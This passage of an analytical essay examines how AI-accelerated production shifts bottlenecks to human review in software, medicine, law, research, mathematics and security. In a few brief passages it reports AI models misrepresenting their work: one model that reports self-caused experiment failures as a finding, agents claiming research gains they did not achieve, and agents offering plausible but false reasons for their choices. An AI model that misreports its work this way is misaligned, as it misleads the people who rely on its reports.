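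App store data are weaker evidence about software that companies write for their own use or for existing customers. Figures on the use of new apps also leave out improvements to old ones. Many firms have long lists of requested features and repairs, so demand may not limit them for years.

If demand were the main limit in the firms Chen and Stratton studied, they would probably need fewer engineers as coding became faster. The August version found no significant change in employment after firms adopted agents. It ruled out a fall of more than 2.9% in total employment, but only a fall of more than 13.8% for engineers, so a modest reduction in engineering jobs is still possible.

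### Was coding ever the bottleneck?

Some engineers think the bottleneck hasn't moved, because coding was never what held software back. An article from the technology publisher O'Reilly says the limits were always product decisions, design reviews, quality assurance, compliance, infrastructure and release procedures. On this view, faster coding just adds to the unfinished work waiting on them.

O'Reilly cites data on 28 million workflows from CircleCI, a service that automatically builds and tests code. Activity was heavy on feature branches, the separate copies in which engineers develop changes, but throughput on the main branch, which holds the accepted code, was flat or falling.

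Jellyfish gave the same explanation first when it listed reasons why a preliminary version of Chen and Stratton's study found no significant increase in features shipped. It said many teams were limited by gathering requirements, making design decisions, reviewing, testing, deploying or coordinating with other teams.

The size of the gain in finished work fits this view well. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) puts writing and testing code at roughly 25% to 35% of software development work. The firms Chen and Stratton studied produced 44% more code with 22.7% less coding labour, or about 1.86 times as much code per hour of coding. If writing and testing code became 1.86 times as fast and nothing else changed, Amdahl's law predicts a total gain of 13% to 19%, and the measured gain was 13.7%.

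A small rise in finished work therefore doesn't prove that a new bottleneck appeared, because firms could have seen the same rise if coding was a small part of the job. But reviews also became much slower, which suggests that faster coding strained review, even if review was already a problem.

The junior engineer in Chen and Stratton's study said that "code review was still the bottleneck", which suggests that it had been one all along. An example in O'Reilly's article suggests instead that the bottleneck moved. Fiona Fung, a director of engineering for Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, said in June 2026 that writing code, writing tests and refactoring rarely slowed her team down any more, and that verification, code review and security had taken their place. Because her team builds a coding agent, this shift has probably gone further there than on most teams.

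A long review queue after adoption is compatible with both explanations, but data from before adoption could distinguish them. The table shows what each would predict.

| Main limit before agents | Evidence before adoption | Evidence after adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | Reviewers have time to spare, and extra coders raise finished work | Finished work rises until reviewers have no spare time |
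| Review | Pull requests already wait in long queues, and extra coders add little finished work | Queues grow, and finished work rises mainly where more people review |
| Deciding what to build | Engineers wait for approved tasks | Engineers run out of approved tasks sooner, and reviewers are not much busier |

The simplest test would be to sort firms by how long their pull requests waited for review before the firms adopted agents. If coding used to be the bottleneck, firms with short waits should have gained the most finished work, because their reviewers could take on more. Short waits would not predict a larger gain if review or product decisions had always been the limit everywhere. Large firms may have had short waits for other reasons, so the test would have to compare firms of similar size that do similar work.

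Researchers could also check what happened when firms hired more coders before they had AI. If finished work rose with each new coder then but no longer rises when firms produce more code, the bottleneck has moved. Jellyfish's records go back to January 2021, early enough for researchers to look for this.

The average results count against the view that product decisions were the only important limit in these firms. Review took much more labour after adoption, and pull requests waited longer for it. The results do not show whether coding or review was the bottleneck before adoption, because the firms moved people into review at the same time as they adopted AI. Even if review was the bottleneck, the extra reviewing could have produced the extra finished work. The 655 firms probably include some that were limited by coding and some that were limited by review, and an average would hide the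 difference.

### Why different measures point to different bottlenecks

A 2025 study by Faros AI, another company that sells engineering analytics, shows how much the diagnosis can depend on the measure. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* reports that the study covered more than 10,000 developers in 1,255 teams. Teams that used AI heavily finished 21% more tasks, and the number of pull requests they merged was 98% higher. But each review took 91% longer, the pull requests had grown by 154%, and the number of bugs was up by 9%. At the organisation level, the study found no measurable improvement in how often software was released, how quickly changes reached users or how often changes failed.

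Longer review times suggest that review was the bottleneck, but the number of merged pull requests suggests it was not, since reviewers were accepting nearly twice as many. The flat release figures suggest a limit after review, perhaps in testing or deployment. Faros compared teams that use AI more with teams that use it less. These teams may differ in other ways, so the figures do not show that AI caused any of the changes.

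The bug count is just as hard to interpret. If the 9% rise in bugs applies to the same teams and period as the other figures, bugs per merged pull request fell by about 45%, but bugs per completed task fell by only about 10%. Customers care about the total, which rose. Chen and Stratton's steadier bug counts may reflect better reviewing or firms with different habits.

The measured delay depends on when timing starts. Jellyfish's *Are AI coding tools making companies more productive?* covered more than 700 companies and 200,000 engineers from November 2025 to January 2026. It found that pull requests were increasing and cycle times were falling, which seems to contradict the longer reviews in Chen and Stratton's study.

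Both findings can be true if the cycle includes the time spent writing. Suppose a change used to take four days to write and one day to review. If an agent halves the writing time and review takes 56% longer, the whole cycle falls from five days to about three and a half. The findings could also differ because Jellyfish looked for correlations with heavy AI use, while Chen and Stratton compared firms before and after adoption.

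A stage's share of labour shows where people spend their time, but a stage can take most of the labour without holding anything up, as when engineers move freely between coding and reviewing. Labour shares can also miss longer working days. Scientific American's *AI was supposed to save coders time* cites studies finding that developers with AI release more software but work longer hours and fix problems after the code goes live. Those repairs are part of the work of checking code, but a measure of review time before approval leaves them out.

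The amount of finished work can also stay flat for reasons unrelated to a bottleneck. Jellyfish suggests that engineers may use the time they save to test or tidy up old code. Firms may also avoid using AI on their most valuable projects because they worry about the risks, or may have adopted it too recently to see results. Chen and Stratton's case for a review bottleneck is stronger than one based on output alone, because pull requests in the same firms also waited longer and more labour went into reviewing them.

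### Two simulated futures

Chen and Stratton also built a model in which AI changes both the amount and the quality of code, and used it to simulate software output to 2031. If review continues at its current pace, output rises by 57.8% by 2031 and then levels off. If review speeds up as quickly as coding, output rises by 341.4%. Over five years, these increases are equivalent to annual growth of about 10% and about 35%.

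Woodruff fears that executives will see this difference and press engineers to make review look faster. A firm could approve more changes automatically, let one AI model approve another's work, or set targets for how quickly engineers merge code. Approval times would fall, just as they would with smaller changes and better tests, but managers might learn months later that nobody had understood the code.

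The higher figure also depends on no other stage becoming the bottleneck before 2031. A firm that reviewed code as fast as agents could write it might run out of good product ideas, or find that its customers did not want so many new features. The app-store results suggest that this has already happened to some developers.

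## Where the bottleneck falls in drafting, analysis, mathematics and security

Software companies can measure a review queue because their tools record when an engineer submits a change and when a colleague approves it. Few other trades keep such records. In law, medicine, research and computer security, the signs of a new bottleneck are often indirect, such as a fine, a withdrawn paper or a conference that changes its rules.

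### Legal and clinical drafting

Patient messages are an exception. American doctors answer many of them through medical-record software that can now draft replies with AI and logs how long doctors spend reading and writing. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication* (Tai-Seale et al., 2024) used these logs to study doctors at the University of California San Diego. With drafts available, the doctors spent 21.8% longer reading and sent replies that were 17.9% longer, while the time they spent replying did not change significantly. They had to read and judge the draft as well as the patient's message, which took up whatever time the draft saved. Newer models write better drafts, so the balance may have improved since.

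Short reading times can mean that reviewers are missing errors. Biro and colleagues (2025), in *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, gave 20 primary care doctors a simulated inbox with AI drafts and planted errors in four of them. Only one doctor dealt with all four errors, and the doctors sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited. A hospital that tracked only delays would have found no bottleneck, because the doctors kept up with the inbox by checking badly.

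AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and write the clinical note, have done somewhat better. Lukac and colleagues (2025), in *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, randomly assigned 238 doctors at the University of California, Los Angeles, to one of two scribes or to neither. One scribe cut the time doctors spent in their notes by about 10% compared with the control group, and the other made no significant difference. The logged time includes both writing and correcting, so the 10% is the saving after checking. Doctors used the better scribe in only about 30% of their visits. If the whole saving came from those visits, the scribe cut the time spent on each of their notes by about a third.

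Notes may be easier to check than replies because the doctor was in the room and remembers what the patient said. To check a drafted reply, the doctor may have to look up test results and prescriptions. Even so, doctors in the trial reported that the scribes' notes occasionally contained clinically significant errors.

In law, the time savings look much larger. In *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz et al., 2025), 127 law students did legal tasks with a reasoning model, with a tool that searches legal sources, or without AI. Productivity rose by 34% to 140% on the tasks where AI clearly helped. The students' working time included whatever checking they thought necessary, but no client or court depended on the result. The reasoning model also introduced some invented material, while work done with the legal search tool contained about as little as work done without AI.

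Some lawyers have filed AI-generated citations without checking them. In 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a filing that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. In June 2025 the High Court in London dealt with a claim against a Qatari bank in which 18 of the 45 authorities cited did not exist. The solicitor had relied on legal research by his client, who had used AI. Damien Charlotin, a researcher who keeps a public database of court decisions about such filings, had recorded more than 500 worldwide by the end of 2025.

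These cases are weaker evidence of a checking bottleneck than they seem, because the lawyers who got into trouble had skipped a quick check. Looking up whether a case exists takes about a minute, so a lawyer could check 45 citations in less than an hour. Reading each case to see whether it supports the argument might take 20 minutes, or 15 hours for the whole filing, so a real shortage of time would appear there. Citations to real cases that don't support the argument are also less likely to reach Charlotin's database, because somebody has to read the case to notice the problem.

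When a lawyer files an AI-assisted draft without checking the citations, the other side's lawyers and the judge have to check them, and they gain nothing from the time that AI saved the author. A firm can therefore become more productive by its own measure while lengthening the queue in court. The published studies could not detect this because they time only the person who drafts.

### Research and data analysis

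Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has tested whether AI could do the work of its own staff. The October 2026 round used 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres and the design of research projects (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each of six models got a workspace, a Google account and about as much background as a new employee would get. Each model had one attempt at each task and no human help.

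Staff then graded the work by hand against the requirements they would apply to a colleague's. The two best models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) counts that as failure, because Epoch would have rejected or returned every piece if an employee had submitted it; someone still has to find and fix each mistake.

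The models did best at coding and data analysis, where the task was clearly defined, and worst at work that called for judgment. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra limited the length of other models' answers so tightly that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models. To catch the mistake, a reader had to know how such experiments go wrong and ask why the runs had failed, because every figure in the report was correct.

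A second round followed in November. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. The two models roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores, so a buyer could not tell from the index how much correction each one's work would need. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and struggle to identify the important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which makes them less suitable as reviewers.

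A higher score reduces repair time more than checking time. Suppose a report has to get 20 things right, and a person needs three minutes to check each one and 15 minutes to repair each failure. At 65%, checking takes an hour and repairs take 105 minutes. At 82%, repairs take 54 minutes, but checking still takes an hour because the reader doesn't know in advance which points are wrong. Checking therefore rises from just over a third of the total time to just over half.

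The hour disappears only when people trust the output enough to stop looking at every point. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. Hong and colleagues expect other tasks to pass the same threshold one by one. If they are right, the time savings will come in jumps, and the average score will be a poor guide to when each jump will happen.

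Epoch graded quality and did not time the graders, so its tests do not show how long checking takes or whether work is piling up. In another Epoch test, agents tried to discover a training technique as good as one from a recent paper they had not seen, and their best result reached 15% of the paper's gain. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) answers "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise". An analyst who receives such a claim needs to know what a real gain would look like before looking for errors, and Epoch's tests suggest that checking that depends on this knowledge is the scarce kind.

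### How Lean checks a proof

Mathematicians have an unusual advantage because a computer can check a proof completely. The main tool for this is Lean, a proof assistant from 2013. It addresses a problem that the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls a "trust bottleneck": no researcher can personally verify every result their work depends on.

Lean is a programming language for definitions, theorems and proofs. Take the theorem that the sum of two even numbers is even. The author first defines "even": a whole number n is even if there is a whole number k such that n = k + k. The proof starts with any two even numbers, a = k + k and b = m + m. It has to supply a number that gives a + b when doubled, and it supplies k + m. It must then derive

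(k + k) + (m + m) = (k + m) + (k + m)

from rules that Lean already has, such as the rule that the order of addition doesn't matter. A small program called the kernel goes through the derivation and rejects it if any step does not follow.

In *Lean*, notes from a lecture at MIT, Freer and Subramanian (2026) stress the division between this small trusted kernel and the untrusted proofs it checks. A proof may come from a mathematician, a student or an AI system, and it may be ugly or needlessly long, but only the kernel has to be right. Lean's chief architect, de Moura (2026), points out in *Lean* that users can also export a proof and check it with a separate program, so a fault in one kernel need not go unnoticed.

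People still have to check that the formal statement means what its author intended. The twin prime conjecture holds that there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by two. Someone might write it for Lean as the claim that for every number N, there are two different primes p and q, both larger than N, such that q − p is at most 2. This claim is trivial to prove, although it looks right. If p is the larger of any two primes above N, then q − p is negative, and so less than 2. Lean would accept the proof, but it would not establish anything about twin primes, because the author forgot to require that q be larger than p.

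A reader can find this mistake in one line, but a statement in advanced mathematics may depend on dozens of definitions, any of which could contain a similar slip. Definitions from Lean's shared library are safer than new ones, since many people have used them and would probably have noticed any faults. Reading the statement and its definitions is still far less work than reading a long proof, so Lean lets people concentrate on a smaller check.

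### From proofs to understanding

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems, and the manuscripts reported solutions or progress on 372 of them (TechSpot, *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model*, 2026). OpenAI estimated that each result took as much computing as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro use (Chen, *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*, 2026).

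In November, the Xena Project, a blog on formal mathematics, reported in *...and the proof is checked in Lean* that about 45% of the papers came with proof code for a computer to check. That left roughly 400 for people to read. If a specialist needs two weeks for a difficult paper, reading each one once would take about 16 years of full-time work.

The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. The company corrected another 14 within a day, according to Actu Alt Plus' *OpenAI retire 3 manuscrits de maths produits par IA* (2026). These 17 manuscripts are 2.4% of the release. That is a poor estimate of the true error rate, because nobody could have read 722 papers in a day and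 some of the 14 corrections may have been minor. But the withdrawals show how errors spread when papers build on each other faster than people read them. A formal proof of the first manuscript's full argument would have exposed the wrong sign before two more papers depended on it.

OpenAI warned in its notes with the release that results without formal proofs might contain errors. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI maths release*, reports that mathematicians who advised the company called the release "the beginning, not the completion". At this point mathematics looked much like software, because AI had sped up the writing and readers had fallen behind.

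Then formal checking sped up as well. Translating a proof into Lean used to be specialised work that often took much longer than writing the proof for human readers. This was already changing in May, when de Moura showed an audience how two mathematicians, Boris Alexeev and Dustin Mixon, had settled a $1,000 prize problem of Paul Erdős and used ChatGPT to write the Lean proof. Linford (2026) reports in *Anthropic opens Fable 5.2 as checkable proof reshapes trust* that in November Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 built a machine-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. A team of mathematicians had been working on the same task since 2024.

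Two weeks later, Anthropic posted a Lean proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem, before any mathematician outside the company had read it, according to Linford (2026) in *Claude claims a math proof as AI agents reshape research*. Mathematicians have usually read a proof to decide whether to believe it, but a computer had already checked this one, so they could read it to find out why the result was true.

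For results with a sound formal statement, checking correctness is therefore no longer the main bottleneck. This is close to what the cotton story predicts, and the change took only weeks. But reading did not get faster, and the output kept growing. Breaking Math's *The Mathematicians Who Bet Their Careers on a Microsoft Side Project* introduces an interview about Lean by saying that AI is producing mathematics "faster than anyone can read it". A Lean certificate doesn't help much with that, because a reader can inspect each step of a formal proof and still not grasp the idea.

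Even before the October release, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, including Terence Tao, had objected. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, published on September 11, they accepted that AI could solve major problems but criticized companies for treating famous problems as a benchmark, when solving them is only a stand-in for the real goal of understanding. For most of history the two went together, because someone who solved a hard problem had usually understood something new on the way.

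The programme committee of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, similarly says in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write a paper on an important problem without understanding it. The previous two conferences drew about 800 submissions each. In November 2026, the public list for the 2027 conference showed 1,665.

The committee's experimental rules limit each person to five papers. Submissions are public and carry the authors' names, and each must include a video in which an author explains the work. Authors and reviewers may both use AI. An author who understands the proof can record a talk in perhaps a few hours. An author who has only the AI's text must first learn the proof or risk explaining it badly in public. The video requirement moves some of the work back from reviewers to authors, much as a software team can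 ask engineers to test their changes before review. But it may favour fluent speakers, and an author can rehearse an explanation that an AI wrote.

The doubling of submissions to STOC is weaker evidence of a bottleneck than a measured delay would be. Researchers may have rushed out results because they feared an AI would get there first, and reviewers with AI help may cope with the larger number. Still, the committee probably would not have capped submissions if it had expected to read them all comfortably. The preprint server arXiv also has a cap, according to Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026).

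Whether human understanding is a stage in producing mathematics depends on who uses the output. For an engineer who needs to know only that an algorithm is correct, a checked proof is finished work. An AI system can also build on a theorem that no person has understood. In both cases people could skip the reading without reducing throughput. The Fields medallists would reply that mathematics exists for human understanding, so unread theorems are unfinished work, like yarn that nobody has woven. More proofs cannot settle this disagreement, because the two sides want different things from a proof.

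### Finding flaws and installing the fixes

Before users are safe from a software flaw, someone has to find and report it, the program's maintainers have to confirm it, write a fix and release it, and everyone who runs the program has to install the new version. AI first sped up the writing of reports, including worthless ones. *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), by Daniel Stenberg, describes the effect on curl, a free tool for transferring data that he leads and that billions of devices contain. About one in twenty of the security reports that curl received in the first half of 2025 identified a real flaw. Each report occupied three or four people for at least half an hour, so the team spent about 35 person-hours reading reports for every real flaw. Stenberg judged that only about a fifth of the reports were AI-generated junk, so AI caused only part of this extra work.

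The newer models find real flaws. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in July that disclosures of software vulnerabilities had jumped after Anthropic's Claude Mythos appeared, a sign that AI was finding flaws in large numbers. A true report takes a maintainer more work than a false one, which can be rejected. For a true report, the maintainer has to write a fix, test that it breaks nothing else, and often correct several older versions too. More accurate AI therefore leaves less work for the people who sort reports and more for the people who repair the code.

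The PHP fixes of October 2026 show the bottleneck moving to installation. An estimated 70% of websites use PHP, a programming language. According to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches*, its developers released emergency fixes on October 21 for two critical flaws that security researchers had reported after audits with OpenAI and Google models. Word of the flaws got out early, and website owners feared that attackers using AI would exploit them before the fixes were installed. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* describes how the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. They did so because they could not make every system safe at once.

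The feared wave of attacks did not follow immediately. By October 26 intruders had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, but SC Media UK had heard of no mass exploitation. The fixes may have reached most important sites in time, or attackers may have been less ready than people feared. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, links to Epoch data in which cyber incidents stayed flat after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. So far, the evidence that defenders have more work is stronger than the evidence that users have suffered more harm.

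Defenders have good reason to hurry anyway, because a published fix shows where the flaw was, and anyone who has not installed it remains exposed. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a controlled test in which a freely downloadable model used fixes that had not yet reached users to build working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each. Organisations now have less time to test a patch before installing it than they did when few attackers could do this quickly.

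But installing a patch in a hurry is risky too. Suppose one emergency patch in 500 causes a serious outage. An organisation that installs ten of these patches a month can expect such an outage about once every four years. At 60 a month, it can expect one about every eight months, even though the patches are no worse. Less testing would shorten the interval further.

Something like this may have happened between November 11 and 17, when outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the National Security Agency, an American intelligence service. The US director of national intelligence attributed the agency's outage to patching flaws that AI had found, according to the Associated Press article *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*. The government and the companies said they had no evidence that the outages were connected. This one explanation doesn't establish a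 trend, and nobody has published a count of failed patches that would. But it does show that finding flaws faster can cause trouble several stages later, even when the people in between have done their jobs.

### How the fields compare

Each field has a different kind of evidence for a new bottleneck, and only the evidence from medicine includes logs of the time people spent on real work.

| Field | What sped up | What now holds work back | Kind of evidence |
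|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical drafting | First drafts of notes and replies | Doctors' reading and correction | Time logs, a randomised trial and planted errors |
| Legal drafting | Research and writing | Checking of sources, partly by opponents and judges | Timed student tasks and court decisions |
| Research analysis | Coding and data work | Judgment about what the results mean, and repair | Hand grading, without timing |
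| Mathematics | Proofs, then formal checks | Understanding | Withdrawals, submission counts and new rules |
| Security | Finding flaws | Repair and installation | Disclosure counts and single incidents |

The fields also differ in how often people have to repeat the slow work. Once Lean has checked a theorem and a few experts have confirmed the statement, later users can rely on it without repeating those checks. A doctor who has carefully read the reply to one patient still has to read the reply to the next. In security, one team can write a fix for everybody, but thousands of organisations must each install it. Even if PHP's developers had written their fix faster, website owners would have had just as many servers to update.

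In some fields, demand may be the first limit. Linford reports, in the edition that covered VP ≠ VNP, that AI agents have written 936 studies and started a journal with its own peer review. If agents both write and review the studies, neither writers nor reviewers are scarce, and the limit is the number of people who want to use the findings. The new apps that hardly anyone opened had the same problem. Demand from patients and litigants may instead grow when messages and lawsuits take less effort, and a doctor or judge has to answer each additional one.

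## Where checking differs from spinning

A Lancashire weaver who ran out of weft had to stop his loom, but a software team that runs out of reviewers can let the code wait, release it unread, or ask the AI that wrote it to review it as well. These differences matter when predicting the next invention from the yarn shortage, because some make an invention less likely and others could bring relief much sooner than it came in cotton.

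### A shortage of yarn and a queue of code

Because review comes after writing, a shortage of reviewers leaves finished code waiting. The closer parallel in cotton is the surplus of yarn that followed the spinning machines, which manufacturers handled for decades mostly by hiring more hand weavers. This parallel suggests that companies will add reviewers first and automate their work much later, and the firms in Chen and Stratton's study did move labour into review. But weaving took so long to mechanise because the early power looms broke the warp, a problem unrelated to weaving's place in the chain, so the parallel can't predict how long review will take to automate.

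The order of the stages also affects how much a bottleneck costs. A weaver without weft lost income every day, so weaving less was no solution. An idle AI agent costs its owner very little, so a company can clear its review queue by writing less code. In *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026), Harjot Gill, who runs the AI review company CodeRabbit, says product managers used to choose carefully what to build because engineers' time was expensive. Now anyone can turn an idea into code, and Gill thinks review is the only check left. He sells review tools, but if he is right, companies could relieve their reviewers by choosing carefully again, without inventing anything.

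A queue is also harder to see than an empty loom. Ronacher compares it to a Starbucks with more mobile orders than it can handle, where customers in the shop cannot tell how many drinks are ahead of theirs.

Still, relieving the bottleneck is worth the same whether the slow stage comes before or after the fast one. If an extra hour of review would let a team release a change worth £500, that hour is still worth £500 after the team pauses its agents, because customers are still waiting for the change. Pausing removes the incentive to invent faster ways of checking only if the waiting work is worth little, as may be true of the apps that hardly anyone opened.

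### Releasing work that nobody has checked

Review limits throughput only while a company insists on it. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, model an economy in which companies can skip it. They number tasks from 0, the easiest to automate, to 1, the hardest. The cost of having AI do task i is

c_A = i/K,

where K combines computing power with reusable knowledge. The cost of having a person check the result is

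c_H = w × t/S,

where w is the wage, t is the time before a mistake would come to light, and S is the checker's experience. For a program that fails to compile, t is a few milliseconds, and for a venture capital investment it is years. A long delay makes checking expensive even if the reading takes only an hour, because the checker has to answer for the result until the outcome is known. An experienced checker can often foresee the outcome, which lowers the cost.

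A company gives a task to AI if c_A is lower than the wage, and it can afford to check the result if c_H is lower than its checking budget, B. These two conditions divide tasks into four zones. In the example below, AI can at first do 40% of tasks for less than the wage, and then K doubles. The company can afford to check half of all tasks, and how hard a task is for AI is unrelated to how hard it is to check.

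| Zone | Is AI cheaper than a person? | Can the company afford to check? | Share of tasks at first | Share after K doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe industrial | Yes | Yes | 20% | 40% |
| Runaway risk | Yes | No | 20% | 40% |
| Human artisan | No | Yes | 30% | 10% |
| Pure tacit | No | No | 30% | 10% |

Catalini and colleagues define the "measurability gap" as the share of tasks that AI can do cheaply minus the share that people can afford to check. Here it grows from −10 to +30 percentage points. Even at −10, a fifth of all tasks were already in the runaway-risk zone. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge that the size of this zone, rather than the gap, determines the danger.

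In the example, people can check half of what AI does both before and after K doubles. That share falls only if the tasks that are harder to automate are also harder to check, or if the checkers lose experience. The amount of unchecked work can double even if neither happens.

Much of the model's pessimism comes from its assumptions. Catalini and colleagues assume that more computing power makes production cheaper but does not change the cost of human checking. In the core model, they also take wages and checking budgets as given and assume that people do less routine work as AI does more. They then prove that AI eventually becomes the cheaper producer for every task, while the safe zone can never be larger than the share of tasks that people can afford to check. The proofs are correct, but they follow almost directly from the assumptions, so they cannot show that checking will stay expensive.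 The model does include AI checkers whose cost falls as computing power grows, but Catalini and colleagues assume that these checkers share the producer's errors and so create false confidence.

The incentive to release work unchecked depends on who pays for mistakes. Suppose one change in a hundred causes £50,000 of damage, and a £200 review would always catch the fault. An unchecked change then causes an average of £500 of damage, so society gains from the review. A company that pays for all the damage will order the review. A company that pays for only a fifth expects to lose £100 per unchecked change, so it saves money by skipping the review. This review is worthwhile for the company only if it pays for at least 40% of the damage.

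To develop this point, Catalini and colleagues sketch an extension in which the company chooses its own checking budget. The best budget rises with the company's liability and with the amount of AI work it uses, since more work puts more at risk. It falls as the AI becomes better aligned with what people want. If liability is close to zero, checking falls to the minimum.

The rise in review labour at the firms Chen and Stratton studied therefore fits the extension better than a simple prediction that companies will stop checking. Software companies pay for many of their own outages, while lawyers who file invented citations leave much of the harm to others. The model is most useful for predicting where checking will lapse, because the incentive to skip it is strongest where the harm falls on outsiders.

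*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) reports that the share of pull requests with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68% at one software company after it gave its developers a "2x" mandate. The share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo earlier changes, fell slightly. This is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but a security fault or a design that is hard to maintain might not lead to a revert for years.

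Companies can skip a check instead of inventing a better one, much as makers of checked cloth used cheap linen instead of waiting for a spinning machine. Competition makes skipping more tempting. MIT Sloan reports Catalini's view that limits on using AI to replace people are unlikely to hold, because companies are under pressure to deploy it. He would rather see investment in tools that monitor AI's output and bring people back in when needed. The main reason to expect such investment even without new laws is that unchecked faults eventually cost people money, including customers who can go elsewhere.

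### The standard reel

Lancashire cotton manufacturers could easily measure the fineness of yarn. Their spinners wound it on a reel 54 inches round, and 560 turns made a hank of 840 yards. Some reels clicked after a set number of turns, and others showed the turns on a dial. Fineness was expressed as a count, the number of hanks in a pound, so an employer could find it by weighing a hank. A hank of count 12 weighed an ounce and a third, and a hank of count 24 weighed half as much. The employer could then pay the spinner a set rate for that count.

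Normandy had no standard reel for cotton. An inspector who visited Rouen in 1773 found reels of different sizes, and John Holker complained that the spinners there spun as they liked. Most of them sold their yarn to dealers or manufacturers, who had to judge each lot for themselves. A spinner who made finer yarn could not easily prove it, so she had less reason to try.

The Lancashire reel did not measure strength or evenness, and it could be used to cheat. A reel 5% too small would make a hank of only 798 yards, which weighed 5% less, so the yarn appeared finer. Courts in the region convicted worsted spinners of similar frauds. Even so, the reel took only a few minutes to use, every honest user got the same result, and the weaver learned something that mattered to him before he began to weave.

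There is no obvious equivalent for a correct analysis. A colleague can catch arithmetic slips by rerunning the calculations from the raw data, but that won't show whether the analyst chose data that can answer the question. Comparing a forecast with later events tests more of what the client cares about, but that may take years.

An engineer can calculate whether a bridge will carry a given load, but that calculation doesn't show whether the town chose the right load or needed a bridge there. Automated tests check whether a program meets the requirements written into them. Someone still has to judge whether those requirements are right and whether the next engineer will be able to change the program safely.

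In the LeadDev survey that Kerner reports, which CodeRabbit sponsored, only 14% of respondents said their organisations had clear standards for reviewing AI-generated code and applied them consistently. A written standard would help, but two reviewers using the same checklist can still disagree about whether a design is sound. To find out whether a trade has anything like a reel, one can give the same piece of work to two competent checkers separately and compare their verdicts.

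Without such a measure, anyone selling a tool that finds faults in business plans will struggle to persuade buyers that the tool finds the important ones.

A good measure would also change what counts as checking. In Catalini and colleagues' model, once someone turns a check into a measurement, such as an automated test, it becomes ordinary production that AI can take over. People are left with the checks that nobody has yet learned to measure. The claim that human checking will be scarce is therefore partly true by definition, and is of little use for predicting how much of today's reviewing will remain.

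But people do invent new measures. English worsted makers had standard reels for measuring yarn by the late sixteenth century, long before anyone had a working spinning machine, and the proof assistant Lean has given mathematicians a roughly comparable standard for proofs. The next invention in checking could be another such measure, without any machine that reads faster than a person.

### When checking is easier than producing

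Someone who looks for the two prime factors of 8,051 by dividing it by each prime number in turn will reach 83 on the 23rd attempt. Checking the answer takes one multiplication, 83 × 97. Many puzzles and mathematical problems are also easier to check than to solve, because a correct answer contains everything a checker needs.

The advantage often disappears when the claim is that something does not exist. If an engineer reports a flaw in a program and supplies an input that makes it crash, a colleague can confirm the flaw by running the program once. If the engineer reports that the program has no flaws, the colleague may have to repeat the whole search. A lot of review involves this second kind of claim, because the reviewer wants to know that nothing important is wrong.

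Catalini and colleagues distinguish easy from shaky verification. Their examples of easy verification are mathematical proofs and predicted protein structures, where a person can confirm the answer without understanding how the AI found it. Proteins are the weaker example, since confirming a structure can take a long laboratory experiment. Their examples of shaky verification are thalidomide, a drug that chemists could make before biologists could test its long-term effects, and the complex mortgage securities that banks sold before the 2008 financial crisis. Both products seemed to work, and people had no adequate way to check them in time.

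Checking can also be harder than producing when the producer knew something that the finished work doesn't show. An engineer may have rejected a simpler design because it failed under heavy use. If the code doesn't record this, the reviewer has to work it out or ask, and an AI agent may answer with a plausible reason that had nothing to do with its choice. At the company with the "2x" mandate, AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer than others to go from first human review to merging. The researchers compared changes by the same developer in the same month and adjusted for their size.

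Even an easy check can become the bottleneck. Suppose a report takes one person ten hours to write and another an hour to check. If AI writes the report in five minutes, the same check takes twelve times as long as the writing. A company should probably still use the AI, because it gets a checked report for about an hour of work instead of eleven. But its output then depends almost entirely on how many reports people can check.

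Whether AI is worth using depends on how long checking takes compared with doing the work by hand. But even when checking is much faster than that, it becomes the bottleneck if AI produces work faster than it can be checked. AI could make production that fast in nearly every trade, including those where checking has always been easy. This problem hardly arose in spinning, because the weaver tested the yarn by using it.

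### Learning to check by doing the work

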